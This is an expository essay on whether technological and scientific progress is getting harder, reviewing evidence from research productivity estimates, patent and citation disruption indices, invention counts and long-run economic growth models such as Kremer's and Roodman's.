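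Crawford's distinction between efficiency and effort is harder to apply to their data. If new instruments double what a researcher can do in a day while the remaining problems become four times as hard, measured research productivity halves. So the estimates of β already include the effect of better methods, and they show that difficulty rose faster than methods improved.

Better equipment also partly reflects greater research effort. In *The Role of R&D Factors in Economic Growth* (2024), Ekerdt estimates that growth in research inputs other than labour accounts for at least 77% of the growth in ideas since the early 1960s. These inputs grew much faster than the research workforce. Dividing research spending by wages can undercount them, because the price of equipment such as computers has risen much less than wages. To the extent that they were undercounted, American research effort grew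 more than 23-fold, and research productivity fell further than Bloom and colleagues estimate.

This also matters for the suggestion that new researchers are less able than earlier ones. When growth stays steady and effort rises, we can estimate only the ratio of λ to β from the data, as in the chip example. If extra researchers add little, λ is small, and β must be small too. But weaker recruits could explain the whole pattern only if λ were zero, meaning that extra research effort added nothing. With λ at 0.75, research productivity in the American economy still falls by 4.1% a year.

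### Germany and China

In a follow-up study cited by Nintil, a blog on science and technology, Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund (2020) applied the same method to firms in Germany and China and found that research productivity had fallen in both countries. This makes it less likely that the US decline has only local causes, such as patent law or the shrinking of corporate laboratories.

The German result is more useful than the Chinese one for testing the fruit-tree model. German firms, like American firms, work close to the limits of existing technology, but under different laws and with different sources of finance. China spent much of the period catching up. A firm that copies foreign machinery can grow very fast with little research, but it has to do more of its own once it has caught up. Its research productivity would therefore fall even if new technology got no harder to develop. Both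 results share the weaknesses of the American firm data, since a mature firm's sales growth slows for many reasons.

### Between research and growth

An invention has to pass through several stages before it raises productivity. A firm must turn it into a product or process, and other firms have to buy it, copy it or build on it. Bloom and colleagues compare research at the start of this chain with growth at the end, so trouble anywhere along the way looks like rising difficulty. One can split their measure in two:

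growth per unit of research = ideas per unit of research × growth per idea

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, measured the two parts separately. They used 45 years of data on every American firm that took out a patent, with patents as their count of ideas. The average number of patents per unit of research spending rose. A firm that increased its research by a given percentage got at least as large an increase in patents as before. They found no systematic long-run decline in patenting once they accounted for research inputs.

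Firms whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in output per worker, and this link stayed fairly steady over four decades. The part of that growth unrelated to patents shrank.

Suppose, for example, that growth in patents adds 1 percentage point to a typical firm's annual productivity growth in both the 1980s and the 2010s, while everything else adds 2 points in the 1980s and half a point in the 2010s. Productivity growth falls from 3% to 1.5%, although inventions contribute the same amount in both decades. Someone who divided total growth by research effort would wrongly attribute the slowdown to inventions.

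If a patent represents about as much invention as it did 40 years ago, these results count strongly against the claim that American firms are running out of ideas. A patent may represent less now, since changes in law and strategy can encourage firms to split one invention among several patents. The stable link between patents and productivity growth is some evidence that it doesn't. The 2025 version of *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* also examines high-quality patents and finds little evidence of a long-run decline common to all firms.

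Bloom and colleagues disagree with Fort and colleagues less than their papers' titles suggest, because Bloom and colleagues count percentage improvements as ideas, while Fort and colleagues count patents. In the patent data, a firm's productivity growth is associated with *growth* in its patents. A firm that does the same amount of research and gets the same number of patents every year therefore gets little of that productivity growth. To keep the growth going, it has to patent more each year, which takes more research unless patents per unit of research keep rising fast enough. So, as in Charles Jones's model of recipes, inventions can be as easy to make as ever while percentage growth still takes more and more research.

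Fort and colleagues do challenge the size of the estimates for the whole economy. If something other than invention slowed growth, then the part of the 41-fold decline that comes from slower growth, a factor of less than two, has little to do with how hard invention is. The remaining factor of 23 comes from rising effort, and their results leave open why so much more research and so many more patents did not speed up growth.

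Firms may increasingly be making one another's inventions obsolete. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, used Census Bureau records to study American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018. They found that a given percentage increase in a firm's research raised its productivity by more in later years than in earlier ones, and that the return on an extra dollar of research also rose sharply. They conclude that the results of research must now lose their value faster, and find a sharp increase in technological rivalry between firms.

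When new inventions destroy the value of rivals' older ones, research can become more effective for each firm but less effective for the economy. If one firm's new process is worth $10 million to it but destroys $8 million of value in a rival's older process, the economy gains $2 million. Bloom and colleagues suggest that established firms may be doing more "defensive" research to protect their market position, and that a decline in basic research may have made other research less productive. Neither explanation implies that there are fewer good inventions left to find, and policy could change both.

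Other writers argue that the obstacle lies in how inventions spread. An essay in Asterisk argues that ideas may have become "harder to sell" rather than harder to find. Coughter's summary of work by Fort and colleagues describes an economy that has become less effective at turning inventions into broad-based growth. In L Rudolf L's terms, these obstacles would be walls. They could explain why the part of firms' growth not linked to patents has shrunk, but so could slower growth in education or weaker demand, because that part includes everything patents don't account for. Nobody has yet shown which is responsible.

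EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* notes that if Bloom and colleagues are right, the falling gain per researcher is the main constraint on productivity growth, and a large supply of AI researchers is what the economy needs. If the main constraint is instead turning inventions into growth, those researchers could multiply the number of inventions while productivity rose much more slowly.

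## Counts of inventions, patent citations and scientists' judgments

A patent can cover anything from a new bottle cap to the transistor, so a rise in patents per unit of research does not show that important inventions are as easy to make as ever. Some researchers therefore count only major inventions or grade discoveries by their importance.

### Lists of major inventions

L Rudolf L, on Strata of the World, lists eleven major innovations for 1920–1970: cars, radio, television, antibiotics, the green revolution, nuclear power, passenger aviation, space travel, effective birth control, radar and lasers. For 1970–2020 he lists six: personal computers, mobile phones, GPS, DNA sequencing, the gene-editing tool CRISPR and mRNA vaccines. He concludes that breakthroughs have come in fewer categories since 1970, but asks whether it is fair to treat everything related to computing as largely one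 thing.

The totals depend heavily on how one groups the inventions:

| Rule for counting | 1920–1970 | 1970–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| As listed | 11 | 6 |
| Merge radio, television and radar; merge personal computers, mobile phones and GPS | 9 | 4 |
| Split computing further, adding the internet, search engines, digital cameras, online shopping and video calls | 11 | 11 |

The last row is unfair to the earlier period, because one could just as easily split cars into buses, lorries and tractors.

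The counts also depend on how each invention is dated. Crawford made similar lists for three half-centuries, with roughly 14 entries for 1870–1920, 12 for 1920–1970 and 5 for 1970–2020. He puts the first cars in 1870–1920, while L Rudolf L puts cars in the next period, when far more people drove them. "Wireless" is on Crawford's first list and "radio" on his second, although they are the same technology.

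A recent invention may also be missing because nobody knows yet how important it will be. This matters less than it used to, because technologies now spread faster. Cowen and Southwood (2019), in *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?*, report that countries took an average of 130 years to adopt the spindle, invented in 1779, and 6 years to adopt the modern internet.

Crawford describes the usual argument over whether progress has slowed. Those who think it has say that most fields other than computing have seen only modest improvements. Their critics find it absurd to leave out the field with the most progress. The first group replies that several fields used to have revolutions at once.

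None of this accounts for research effort. American research effort grew by about 4.3% a year in Bloom and colleagues' data, so the second half-century had about eight times as much as the first. If major inventions had stayed equally hard to make, L Rudolf L's second list would have about 90 entries, or about 50 if researchers partly duplicate each other's work (λ = 0.75). A consistent count is unlikely to find that many, so major inventions probably took more research in the later period, although the lists can't show why. L Rudolf L mentions that computing may have drawn talent away from other fields, in which case inventions in those fields became rarer partly because fewer people were looking for them.

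Chemical elements are easier to count. The blog Slate Star Codex points out that chemists and physicists have discovered them at a fairly steady rate while the number of scientists has grown enormously. An alchemist found phosphorus in urine in 1669. An international team made element 117 by shipping an unstable isotope from Tennessee to Russia and bombarding it with a rare form of calcium in a particle accelerator. This clearly fits the fruit-tree model, but people can make only a limited number of elements, whereas technology can branch into new fields.

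Slate Star Codex argues that, by default, we should expect exponentially growing effort to produce steady progress in every field. If the ten founders of psychology had ten revolutionary insights, nobody would expect 100,000 psychologists to have 100,000. The default is reasonable, but the blog explains it by saying that the low-hanging fruit has gone, which restates the fruit-tree model and adds no independent evidence for it.

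### Kurzweil's milestones

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil plotted milestones from the origin of life to the computer, taken from 15 lists by scientists and reference works. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone happened and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line, and the time between milestones shrinks toward the present. Kurzweil presents this as evidence that progress accelerates.

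The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, who had compiled many of the lists, objected that they contain too many recent events and that people choose milestones subjectively. A bias toward recent events can make a constant rate look like acceleration. Suppose that important events happen at a constant rate, but their chance of making the list is inversely proportional to their age, so an event from 1,000 years ago is half as likely to be included as one from 500 years ago. The list will then contain about as many events from 1,000 to 500 years ago as from 500 to 250 years ago. If the listed milestones happened 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago, the gaps between them are 500, 250 and 125 years. These points form a straight line on Kurzweil's axes, even though the rate of events hasn't changed.

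Combining 15 lists averages out individual authors' preferences but can't remove a bias they share. Modis drew the opposite conclusion about the future from this kind of data. *The 'crisis of noosphere' as a limiting factor* (Lahoz-Beltra, 2014) recounts that he expected milestones to become rarer, arguing that natural growth follows S-curves, which look exponential at first.

### Innovations per head

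Jonathan Huebner, a physicist working for the US Navy, counted more than 7,000 events from a history of science and technology and adjusted for world population. In a 2005 paper, he found that innovation per head had peaked in 1873 and declined since. By his estimate, the world in 2005 produced about seven important developments per billion people each year, the same rate as in 1600.

The total number of developments per year has grown much more than the rate per head. With about 0.55 billion people in 1600 and 6.5 billion in 2005, seven per billion comes to about 4 developments a year in 1600 and 45 in 2005. Cowen and Southwood find that in many other measures of progress, too, rates per head have slowed while totals have held up well. The total is the right measure of how fast technology advances. Measuring difficulty requires dividing the total by research effort, for which population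 is a poor substitute. Research has grown faster than population, so developments per researcher must have fallen by more than developments per head.

The futurist John Smart replied in the same journal that more and more innovation happens inside machines and software, where historians are unlikely to notice it. A history book might have one entry for the car engine and none for the thousands of later improvements to the software that controls it. This could explain some of the decline since the mid-twentieth century, but it is a weaker explanation for a decline that began in the 1870s. The count also weights every event equally, so it can't distinguish many small advances from a few large ones.

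### Testing for bursts

For the random model, the timing of inventions matters more than their total number. Even independent events sometimes fall close together, so the "innovation burst" that L Rudolf L describes in the middle of the twentieth century could have occurred by chance. If major inventions arrive independently at a steady average rate, the number per year follows a *Poisson distribution*, in which the variance equals the mean. If they cluster more than they would by chance, the variance is larger than the mean.

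For example, here are two imaginary decades with 20 major inventions each:

| | Inventions in each year | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decade A | 3, 1, 2, 0, 4, 2, 1, 4, 2, 1 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Decade B | 0, 0, 1, 7, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 7.1 |

Decade A's variance is close to its mean, as expected for independent events, even though the decade looks uneven. For decade B, the squared differences from the mean add up to 64, and dividing by the mean gives 32. If inventions were independent and came at a steady rate, this result would exceed about 17 only one time in twenty and reach 32 roughly once in 5,000.

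A change in the average rate can also raise the variance. If inventions arrive at an average of one a year for 50 years and three a year for the next 50, the yearly count over the century has a mean of 2 and a variance of about 3, even if inventions arrive independently of one another. A researcher therefore has to allow for a long-term trend before looking for bursts.

Silverberg and Verspagen, the economists who developed the percolation model, ran such tests in 2003 on a series of basic innovations from the eighteenth century onwards. Other economists had claimed that basic innovations came in clusters, which drove long waves of growth. Silverberg and Verspagen defined several kinds of clustering and found evidence only for the weakest, in which the counts vary more than they would under a Poisson distribution. They concluded that supporters of long waves had claimed more than the evidence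 justified.

The random model predicts irregular bursts, so this result is modest evidence for it. But a burst of inventions can also come from a temporary increase in effort. Governments spent heavily on radar, nuclear weapons and penicillin during the Second World War, and these would look like a cluster even if none of them had suddenly become easier.

### Breakthroughs in patent texts

Kelly, Papanikolaou, Seru and Taddy (2021), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, used software to identify important inventions. They compared the wording of each American patent since 1840 with that of earlier and later patents, giving more weight to terms that were rare at the time. A patent's score is its similarity to later patents divided by its similarity to earlier ones, so similarities of 0.3 and 0.1 give a score of 3. After adjusting for differences between years, they classed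 the top 10% of patents as breakthroughs.

Breakthroughs per person came in three waves. The first was in the second half of the nineteenth century, when electricity and transport were prominent. The second was in the 1920s and 1930s, with chemicals and electricity prominent, and the third has run from the 1980s onwards, with computers and communications prominent. The third wave is evidence against the idea that major inventions have become rare since 1970, although it is concentrated in the field that makes L Rudolf L's lists so hard to compare.

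The waves fit the random model better than a steady rise or fall would. However, the number of breakthroughs also depends on the number of patents, which rose steeply from the 1980s, partly because of legal changes. The number of researchers was also growing, so more breakthroughs per capita need not mean more per researcher. The method adjusts for differences between years, so it can't show whether the average patent became more or less important.

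### The disruption index

Park, Leahey and Funk used citations instead. In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, they analysed 45 million scientific papers and 3.9 million patents and concluded that both had become much less "disruptive" since the middle of the twentieth century. Their measure, the *disruption index* or CD index, is based on the assumption that people who build on a new discovery cite it without citing the older work behind it, while those who build on an incremental advance tend to cite both.

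Suppose paper F has two references, A and B, and five later papers cite at least one of these three:

| Later papers | Cite F? | Cite A or B? | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1, P2 and P3 | Yes | No | I |
| P4 | Yes | Yes | J |
| P5 | No | Yes | K |

With n for the number of papers in each group, the formula, which *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025) also uses, is:

CD = (n_I − n_J) / (n_I + n_J + n_K) = (3 − 1) / (3 + 1 + 1) = 0.4

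The index runs from −1, when every later paper cites both F and its references, to 1, when every later paper cites F but none of its references. Park, Leahey and Funk counted citations in the first five years after publication. Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, while a famous paper by Kohn and Sham on calculating the behaviour of electrons scores −0.22. In the physical sciences, the average fell from 0.36 in 1945 to about zero, according to Physics World's *Progress could be slowing down in science and technology, finds study*.

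### Missing references and longer reference lists

Gaps in a database can distort the index. In the toy network, if the database is missing F's reference list, P4 seems to cite only F, and P5 drops out of the calculation. The score then rises from 0.4 to 4/4 = 1, the maximum. If old papers have more missing references than new ones, the average score will fall over time as record-keeping improves.

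*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), by Vincent Holst and colleagues, makes this argument. The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* reports that the original analysis included about 970,000 papers with a score of 1, mostly because they had no recorded references. Holst and colleagues checked a random sample of 100 papers without recorded references and found that 93 did have some. Once they corrected for such errors, most of the decline disappeared. Vincent Ginis, who led the work, told Vrije Universiteit Brussel that the earlier study is not a reliable basis for saying science is becoming less groundbreaking, but that this doesn't mean it is becoming more so.

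Patent data have a similar problem because they start in 1976. A patent from 1980 that built mostly on work from the 1960s seems to build on almost nothing. When Macher, Rutzer and Weder added the earlier citations, the average disruption score for 1980 dropped from 0.39 to 0.09, according to the University of Basel's *Research has lost none of its innovative drive*. The corrected average still fell by more than half, to 0.04 in 2005, but the number of highly disruptive patents rose over the long term.

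Alexander Petersen and colleagues blame *citation inflation*. In *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023), they argue that growing reference lists push the index towards zero. Suppose F also cites a popular handbook, and 15 later papers cite the handbook but not F. Group K grows from 1 to 16 and F's score drops to 2/20 = 0.1, although researchers use F as before. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) tests this by comparing ordinary articles in the journal *PNAS* with longer ones from its PNAS Plus section. In that paper's analysis, disruptiveness rose slightly between 2005 and 2015.

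### The authors' reply and the state of the dispute

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, reply that the decline remains when they leave out papers without references. In the database that Holst and colleagues used, the average paper's disruptiveness still fell by about 16 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. In Park, Leahey and Funk's own data, with the critics' adjustment, the index fell by 0.082 for papers over the same period and by 0.155 for patents between 1980 and 2010.

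They also found serious problems in the critics' database. About a fifth of the works they could check were editorials, obituaries, book reviews and other non-research items, and the sample included 456 *For Dummies* guides. Such works have no references because they cite nothing. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues checked by hand, 48 were also in Web of Science, the main source for the 2023 study, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded there. This is a strong reply to the claim about missing references for papers, but a weaker one for patents, because an adjustment for patents with no recorded references doesn't catch those with only some missing.

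Another disagreement concerns shuffled citation networks, in which every paper keeps its number of references and citations but the links are random. The average index falls in these networks too, which Holst and colleagues took as proof that the decline is an artefact. Park and colleagues replied that they would expect a similar fall, because shuffling in effect leaves n_K unchanged. When they removed n_K from the formula, the index still fell in the real network but stayed flat in the shuffled ones.

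Park and colleagues call the remaining decline for papers, 0.082, large because it is about equal to the gap between the scores of an average paper (0.040) and an average Nobel-winning one (0.131). But that gap is tiny on a scale from −1 to 1. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, point out that F scores 0.33, well above the Nobel average, if just two papers cite it without its references and one cites both. The decline is also less than a quarter of the drop originally reported for the physical sciences, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because the smaller one comes from a regression with several other adjustments.

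*Nature* published the critique and the reply on 12 August 2026, and Holst and colleagues have since posted a further response online. They say they reconstructed the Web of Science analysis, but Funk says they did so improperly. The Web of Science licence prevented Park and colleagues from sharing all their data, which makes the dispute hard for others to settle. Curry and Waltman (2026), in *Disruption eruption*, took no side and described the debate as unsettled. The evidence so far suggests that the index fell, but by much less than the 2023 graphs showed.

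*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu, Park, Leahey and Funk, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which found a decline in disruptiveness. Many of these studies use the same index on overlapping data, so they share its biases. Those that don't rely on citations are more useful. One used the text of American patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others measured how closely products resemble one another and found that new car models and mobile phones had become less disruptive too. The exceptions include fetal surgery and, after 2014, AI research, as one would expect if new fields open fresh opportunities.

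### Disruption and difficulty

Even with perfect citation data, the index might measure citing habits more than originality. Larrègue and Gingras looked at the country results in another large study that used the index, by Cui and colleagues (2026). Iraq and Nigeria ranked highest, with positive scores for 57.5% and 56% of their papers, compared with 26.9% for China. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that small or poorly funded research systems may have unusual referencing practices, or that their authors may cite local work in place of widely cited foreign work. If citing habits can distort comparisons between countries this much, they can also distort comparisons between decades.

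The average score can fall without the number of breakthroughs falling. One of the studies in the inventory by Wu and colleagues found that the share of papers with a positive score fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. There were far more scientists in 2020, so if the index is valid, each highly disruptive paper took more research effort, as in the fruit-tree model.

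But disruptive advances are only one kind of progress. Engineers steadily made transistors smaller by building on earlier designs, and patents for such work would tend to get low disruptiveness scores however large the gains were. A field can therefore become less disruptive without its advances getting smaller or harder to make.

### Asking scientists

For a 2018 article in *The Atlantic*, Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen showed 93 physicists at leading universities pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries and asked which was more important. From 1,370 comparisons, they worked out how often discoveries from each decade won. Those from the 1910s to the 1930s, when physicists developed quantum mechanics, won most often. In chemistry and medicine, scientists rated later discoveries slightly higher than earlier ones. The results stop at the end of the 1980s because there had been few prizes for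 more recent work.

Collison and Nielsen concluded that science was producing far less per scientist and per dollar, because effort had increased enormously while the importance of the best discoveries had barely changed. In a passage that Crawford quotes, they explain this by saying that science has stayed "too focused on established fields".

Roughly equal ratings suggest that discoveries have become harder to make. Suppose a field grows tenfold and the Nobel committee always picks the best discovery of the year. If each scientist is as likely as before to make a great discovery, the best discovery from the larger group should beat the best from the smaller one 10 times out of 11. If judges prefer the later discovery only about half the time, great discoveries have probably become rarer per scientist.

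The inference holds only if the judges can compare discoveries fairly across a century. Physicists learn quantum mechanics as students, and most of their later work builds on it, so they may rate it above a recent discovery whose uses are still unknown. Nobel committees also don't always choose the best discovery, and their prizes leave out most of engineering and computing. The survey is therefore better evidence about basic science than about technology, and basic science is where L Rudolf L already thought the fruit-tree model was strongest.

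Scientists' judgments can rank discoveries within a field, including ones that no single physical unit could compare, but they can't show how much more important one discovery is than another. A physicist may consider the discovery of the neutron more important than that of a later particle without being able to say whether it was twice or twenty times as important. Even a perfect ranking combined with perfect data on research effort would therefore not give a value for β.

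## Long-run economic growth

Scientists can rank discoveries, but they can't say how much bigger one is than another. Economic output gives a common scale, because a better plough and a better computer both let people produce more from the same resources. Rough estimates of population and output also go back thousands of years, long before anyone kept records of research. They show growth speeding up enormously. This fits the Kurzweilian model, but it could also have happened because there were more people to have ideas, even if the ideas were no easier to find.

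### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned this second explanation into a model with three steps:

1. Output depends on technology A, population P and a fixed amount of land. If the population doubles and technology stays the same, output less than doubles, so income per person falls.
2. Population grows when income is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below. Technology therefore sets the size of the population. If landowners receive a third of output, doubling A supports eight times as many people.
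3. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention without using it up. Technology therefore grows at a rate proportional to P.

Together, these steps imply that a population's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size. If 100 million people increase by 0.05% a year, a billion will increase by 0.5% a year. This is *hyperbolic growth*, which would reach infinity at a finite date if nothing interrupted it.

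Step 3 is the idea production function with λ = 1, β = 0 and the whole population counted as research effort. A given percentage improvement is equally hard at every stage, so all of the acceleration comes from the growing population.

Kremer also considered other values of λ and β. With a land share of one third, the population's growth rate is proportional to P^(λ − β/3). For λ = 1, this gives:

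| β | Difficulty of each percentage improvement | Change in growth rate when population doubles |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Falls | × 2.2 |
| 0 | Constant | × 2 |
| 1 | Rises | × 1.6 |
| 2 | Rises | × 1.3 |
| 3 | Rises | None |
| 3.4 | Rises | × 0.9 |

Growth accelerates for any β below 3, so an accelerating economy is compatible with a fairly steep fruit-tree model.

Kremer tested the model on population estimates from one million BC to 1990. Population grew by less than 0.001% a year between 200,000 BC and 10,000 BC, by 0.037% a year from then to the year 1, by 0.073% a year until 1600, and by about 2% a year in the 1960s. Annual growth was roughly half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people.

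These data alone can't separate λ from β, so Kremer combined them with modern growth rates of 2% a year for productivity and 1% for population. In the notation used here, this gives β = 0.6 and λ = 1.2. These values imply that percentage improvements get harder while absolute improvements get easier, and that each person is slightly more inventive in a larger population.

Kremer also argues against a negative β, which is the proportional form of the Kurzweilian model. If β were negative, the growth rate would rise faster and faster, even with a constant population. Growth in income per person rose from 0.5% to 2% a year during the nineteenth century, but did not rise another 1.5 points in the twentieth. The argument is stronger because research effort was also rising. Kremer concedes that β might have changed over time, and suggests that a group of related inventions may have made progress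 temporarily easier around the industrial revolution. These inventions would be a key technology, as in the random model.

Geography provided another test. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut five regions off from one another. By 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, in order of land area. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island, the smallest region, had died out. If land area made no difference, the chance of this order would be 1 in 120.

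The ranking supports the link between population and invention, but the regions also differed in climate and native plants and animals. When Kremer calibrated the model to the Old World, it predicted only about a sixth of the actual population density of the Americas.

Population growth may be only part of the explanation. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) simulates an economy in which the number of new ideas per year rises 110,000-fold between 25,000 BC and the twentieth century. A larger population accounts for a factor of 108, and a larger share of resources going to inventors accounts for a factor of 245. Only a factor of 4 comes from earlier discoveries making new ideas easier to produce. Jones adjusted the inventors' share to match the population record, so the factor of 245 may include the effects of other changes that the model omits. Still, the simulation shows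 that falling difficulty need only account for a small part of the acceleration.

### An economy that reaches infinity

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extended a hyperbolic population curve and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. They were probably joking. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. Kremer's full model allows for such a fall, because it assumes that people have fewer children once technology grows faster than population and raises incomes.

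Growth in total output has slowed less than population growth. In a 2020 report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, David Roodman fitted a model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. In his model, the growth rate can rise with the size of the economy, and random shocks raise or lower output with lasting effects.

Simulated histories from this model vary widely. In one of the 20 that Roodman plotted, output explodes by 3000 BC, and in others it still hasn't exploded by AD 5000. When the model starts from actual output in 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The probability that output never explodes is about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

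That tiny probability assumes that the model is right, and Roodman's own checks cast doubt on that. For each date, he fitted the model only to earlier data and compared its forecast with actual output. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above nearly all the simulated paths, while the four observations since 1990 were low relative to the forecasts. The industrial revolution was therefore more abrupt than the model predicts, and recent growth has been slower and steadier.

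Roodman also explored why an economy might accelerate. Suppose it has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In the first generation, investment adds one unit to each input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. In the next generation the economy can invest four times as much, so each input rises from 2 to 6 and output rises ninefold, to 36.

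In this example, a given investment always adds the same absolute amount of technology, so β is 1. As in the models Sandberg discusses, investment grows faster than difficulty. Roodman notes that explosive growth can occur even when ideas are getting harder to find.

He doesn't expect output to become infinite. He thinks the infinity shows that the model stops being accurate when something it leaves out becomes important, such as the time inventions take to spread or the depletion of natural resources. When he added resource depletion to a simulation, the explosion turned into a collapse. He concludes that the economy's long-run path is unstable, that output could soar or plunge, and that AI is the most plausible cause of another explosion.

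### One acceleration or several

Ben Garfinkel challenges both the data and the hyperbolic curve in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He thinks growth clearly sped up around the industrial revolution, but sees almost no evidence that this continued a much older hyperbolic trend. A one-off transition from slow to fast growth fits the data at least as well.

The early data are extremely weak. As far as Garfinkel can tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Changing such estimates can reverse the apparent trend in growth. Kremer's table puts the world population at 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, so average growth rises from 0.037% a year in the first period to 0.061% in the second. If the population in the year 1 was 50% larger, growth instead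 falls from 0.042% to 0.034%.

Different data sets don't provide independent confirmation either, because they share sources. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), Angus Maddison drew heavily on a 1978 book by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for the years before 1500, and Brad De Long used Kremer's population figures. Kremer's figures come mostly from the same book. Hanson (2000), an early study of growth in world output, uses De Long's series.

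Kremer had considered measurement error. If historians underestimate population at one date, growth up to the next date looks too fast, so random errors make small populations appear to grow quickly, which works against his theory. McEvedy and Jones also thought that population rose after major inventions and then levelled off, so they are unlikely to have built hyperbolic growth into their estimates. These points answer the charge of bias well, but the information about ancient growth is still missing.

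Garfinkel also argues that Kremer probably overstates the role of innovation in early growth, and that Kremer's model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if a key parameter is estimated from recent data. In the table above, the model does not predict hyperbolic growth with the β of 3.4 that Bloom and colleagues estimated for the modern American economy. But growth would still accelerate with the β of about 1.1 that allows for large unmeasured gains, or with a land share of one tenth, which Kremer also considers.

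A commenter on Garfinkel's essay defends the smooth curve, arguing that a model with three periods of exponential growth, for hunting, farming and industry, has more parameters than a single curve and so should fit better even if it is wrong. The commenter adds that the three-period model fits poorly after 1500, where the data are best, because growth kept accelerating for centuries. The commenter agrees that estimates for the years 1 to 1500 are too uncertain to settle the matter, but thinks the whole period from 10,000 BC to 1500 provides only about a third of the relevant evidence.

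Growth in world totals can also change abruptly when no country's growth rate has changed. Suppose 1% of the world economy grows at 5% a year and the rest at 0.1%. The total then grows at about 0.15% a year. Within a century, the fast-growing part makes up half of the total, and the total grows at about 2.5% a year.

A few separate changes in the growth rate would favour the random model if key technologies caused them. If better institutions or more inventors caused them, the difficulty of progress need not have changed. A smooth acceleration fits a Kurzweilian model of absolute improvements, but it also fits a fruit-tree model of percentage improvements with a growing population. Knowing whether growth changed in steps or accelerated smoothly therefore wouldn't settle the sign of β.

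### The slowdown since the 1970s

Modern statistics are much better, and they show growth slowing in the richest countries. Tyler Cowen's *The Complacent Class*, which Cowen and Southwood quote, gives these rates of TFP growth for the United States:

| Period | TFP growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1919–1948 | Well over 2% |
| 1948–1973 | About 2% |
| 1973–1995 | About 0.5% |
| Mid-1990s to early 2000s | At times 2% or more |
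| From the 2008 financial crisis to the late 2010s | Well below 1% |

The subtitle of Cowen's 2011 book *The Great Stagnation* includes a fruit-tree explanation, *How America Ate All the Low-Hanging Fruit of Modern History*. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon argues in detail that the century from 1870 to 1970 was unique, because many of its inventions could happen only once and others reached natural limits. For example, a house can get its first running water only once, and replacing horses with cars changed daily life far more than later improvements to cars did.

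Gordon's examples show that later advances in the same areas were smaller, but they don't show that new areas are harder to open. Some of his explanation also fits the random model. Cowen and Southwood describe a *general-purpose technology*, such as fossil-fuelled machinery, as one on which inventors can build many others. Growth is fast while they find new uses for it and slows when the best uses are gone. This resembles a valley in Hall's technium, and growth could speed up again if another valley opened.

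Cowen and Southwood also report the objection that watchmaking and shipbuilding improved greatly during the industrial revolution, although neither had much to do with fossil fuels. People may have become better at improving things in general, in which case exhausting one technology would matter less.

### Taller ladders

In *The Past and the Future of Innovation*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2017) argues that the fruit-tree model leaves out how science and technology help each other. He compares science to building taller ladders to reach higher fruit. Before the industrial revolution, people made iron without metallurgy and practised medicine without microbiology. They rarely knew why their techniques worked, which made the techniques hard to improve. Later inventors could draw on scientific explanations, and scientists could use the better instruments that inventors had built.

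X-ray crystallography, for example, dates from 1912 and was crucial to finding the structure of DNA about forty years later. Mokyr says it also contributed to 29 other Nobel-winning projects. In a column for VoxEU, he adds that computers let scientists search huge bodies of knowledge almost instantly and for free, which should help offset the burden of knowledge.

This is the strongest historical reason to expect Kurzweilian feedback, but instruments have to improve faster than the remaining discoveries get harder. Research productivity in the American economy has fallen despite better instruments, which suggests that they haven't kept up. Mokyr himself claims that technological progress need not slow down. That could be true even if discoveries get harder, as long as research effort grows fast enough.

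His other argument is that new techniques often create new problems, as when bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic, so people never run out of reasons to invent. He calls this "bite-back". It explains why demand for technology should last, but it doesn't make invention easier. It can even divert research into maintenance, as the evolution of crop pests does.

### Output that statistics miss

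Mokyr also doubts that TFP measures technology well enough to show a slowdown. Suppose a wind farm produces electricity for 15.5 cents per kilowatt-hour and replaces a fossil-fuel plant that produced it for 15 cents. Measured TFP falls by about 3%, even though the wind farm avoids the old plant's damage to the climate. Past statistics omitted that damage, so they overstated earlier progress and may exaggerate the later slowdown.

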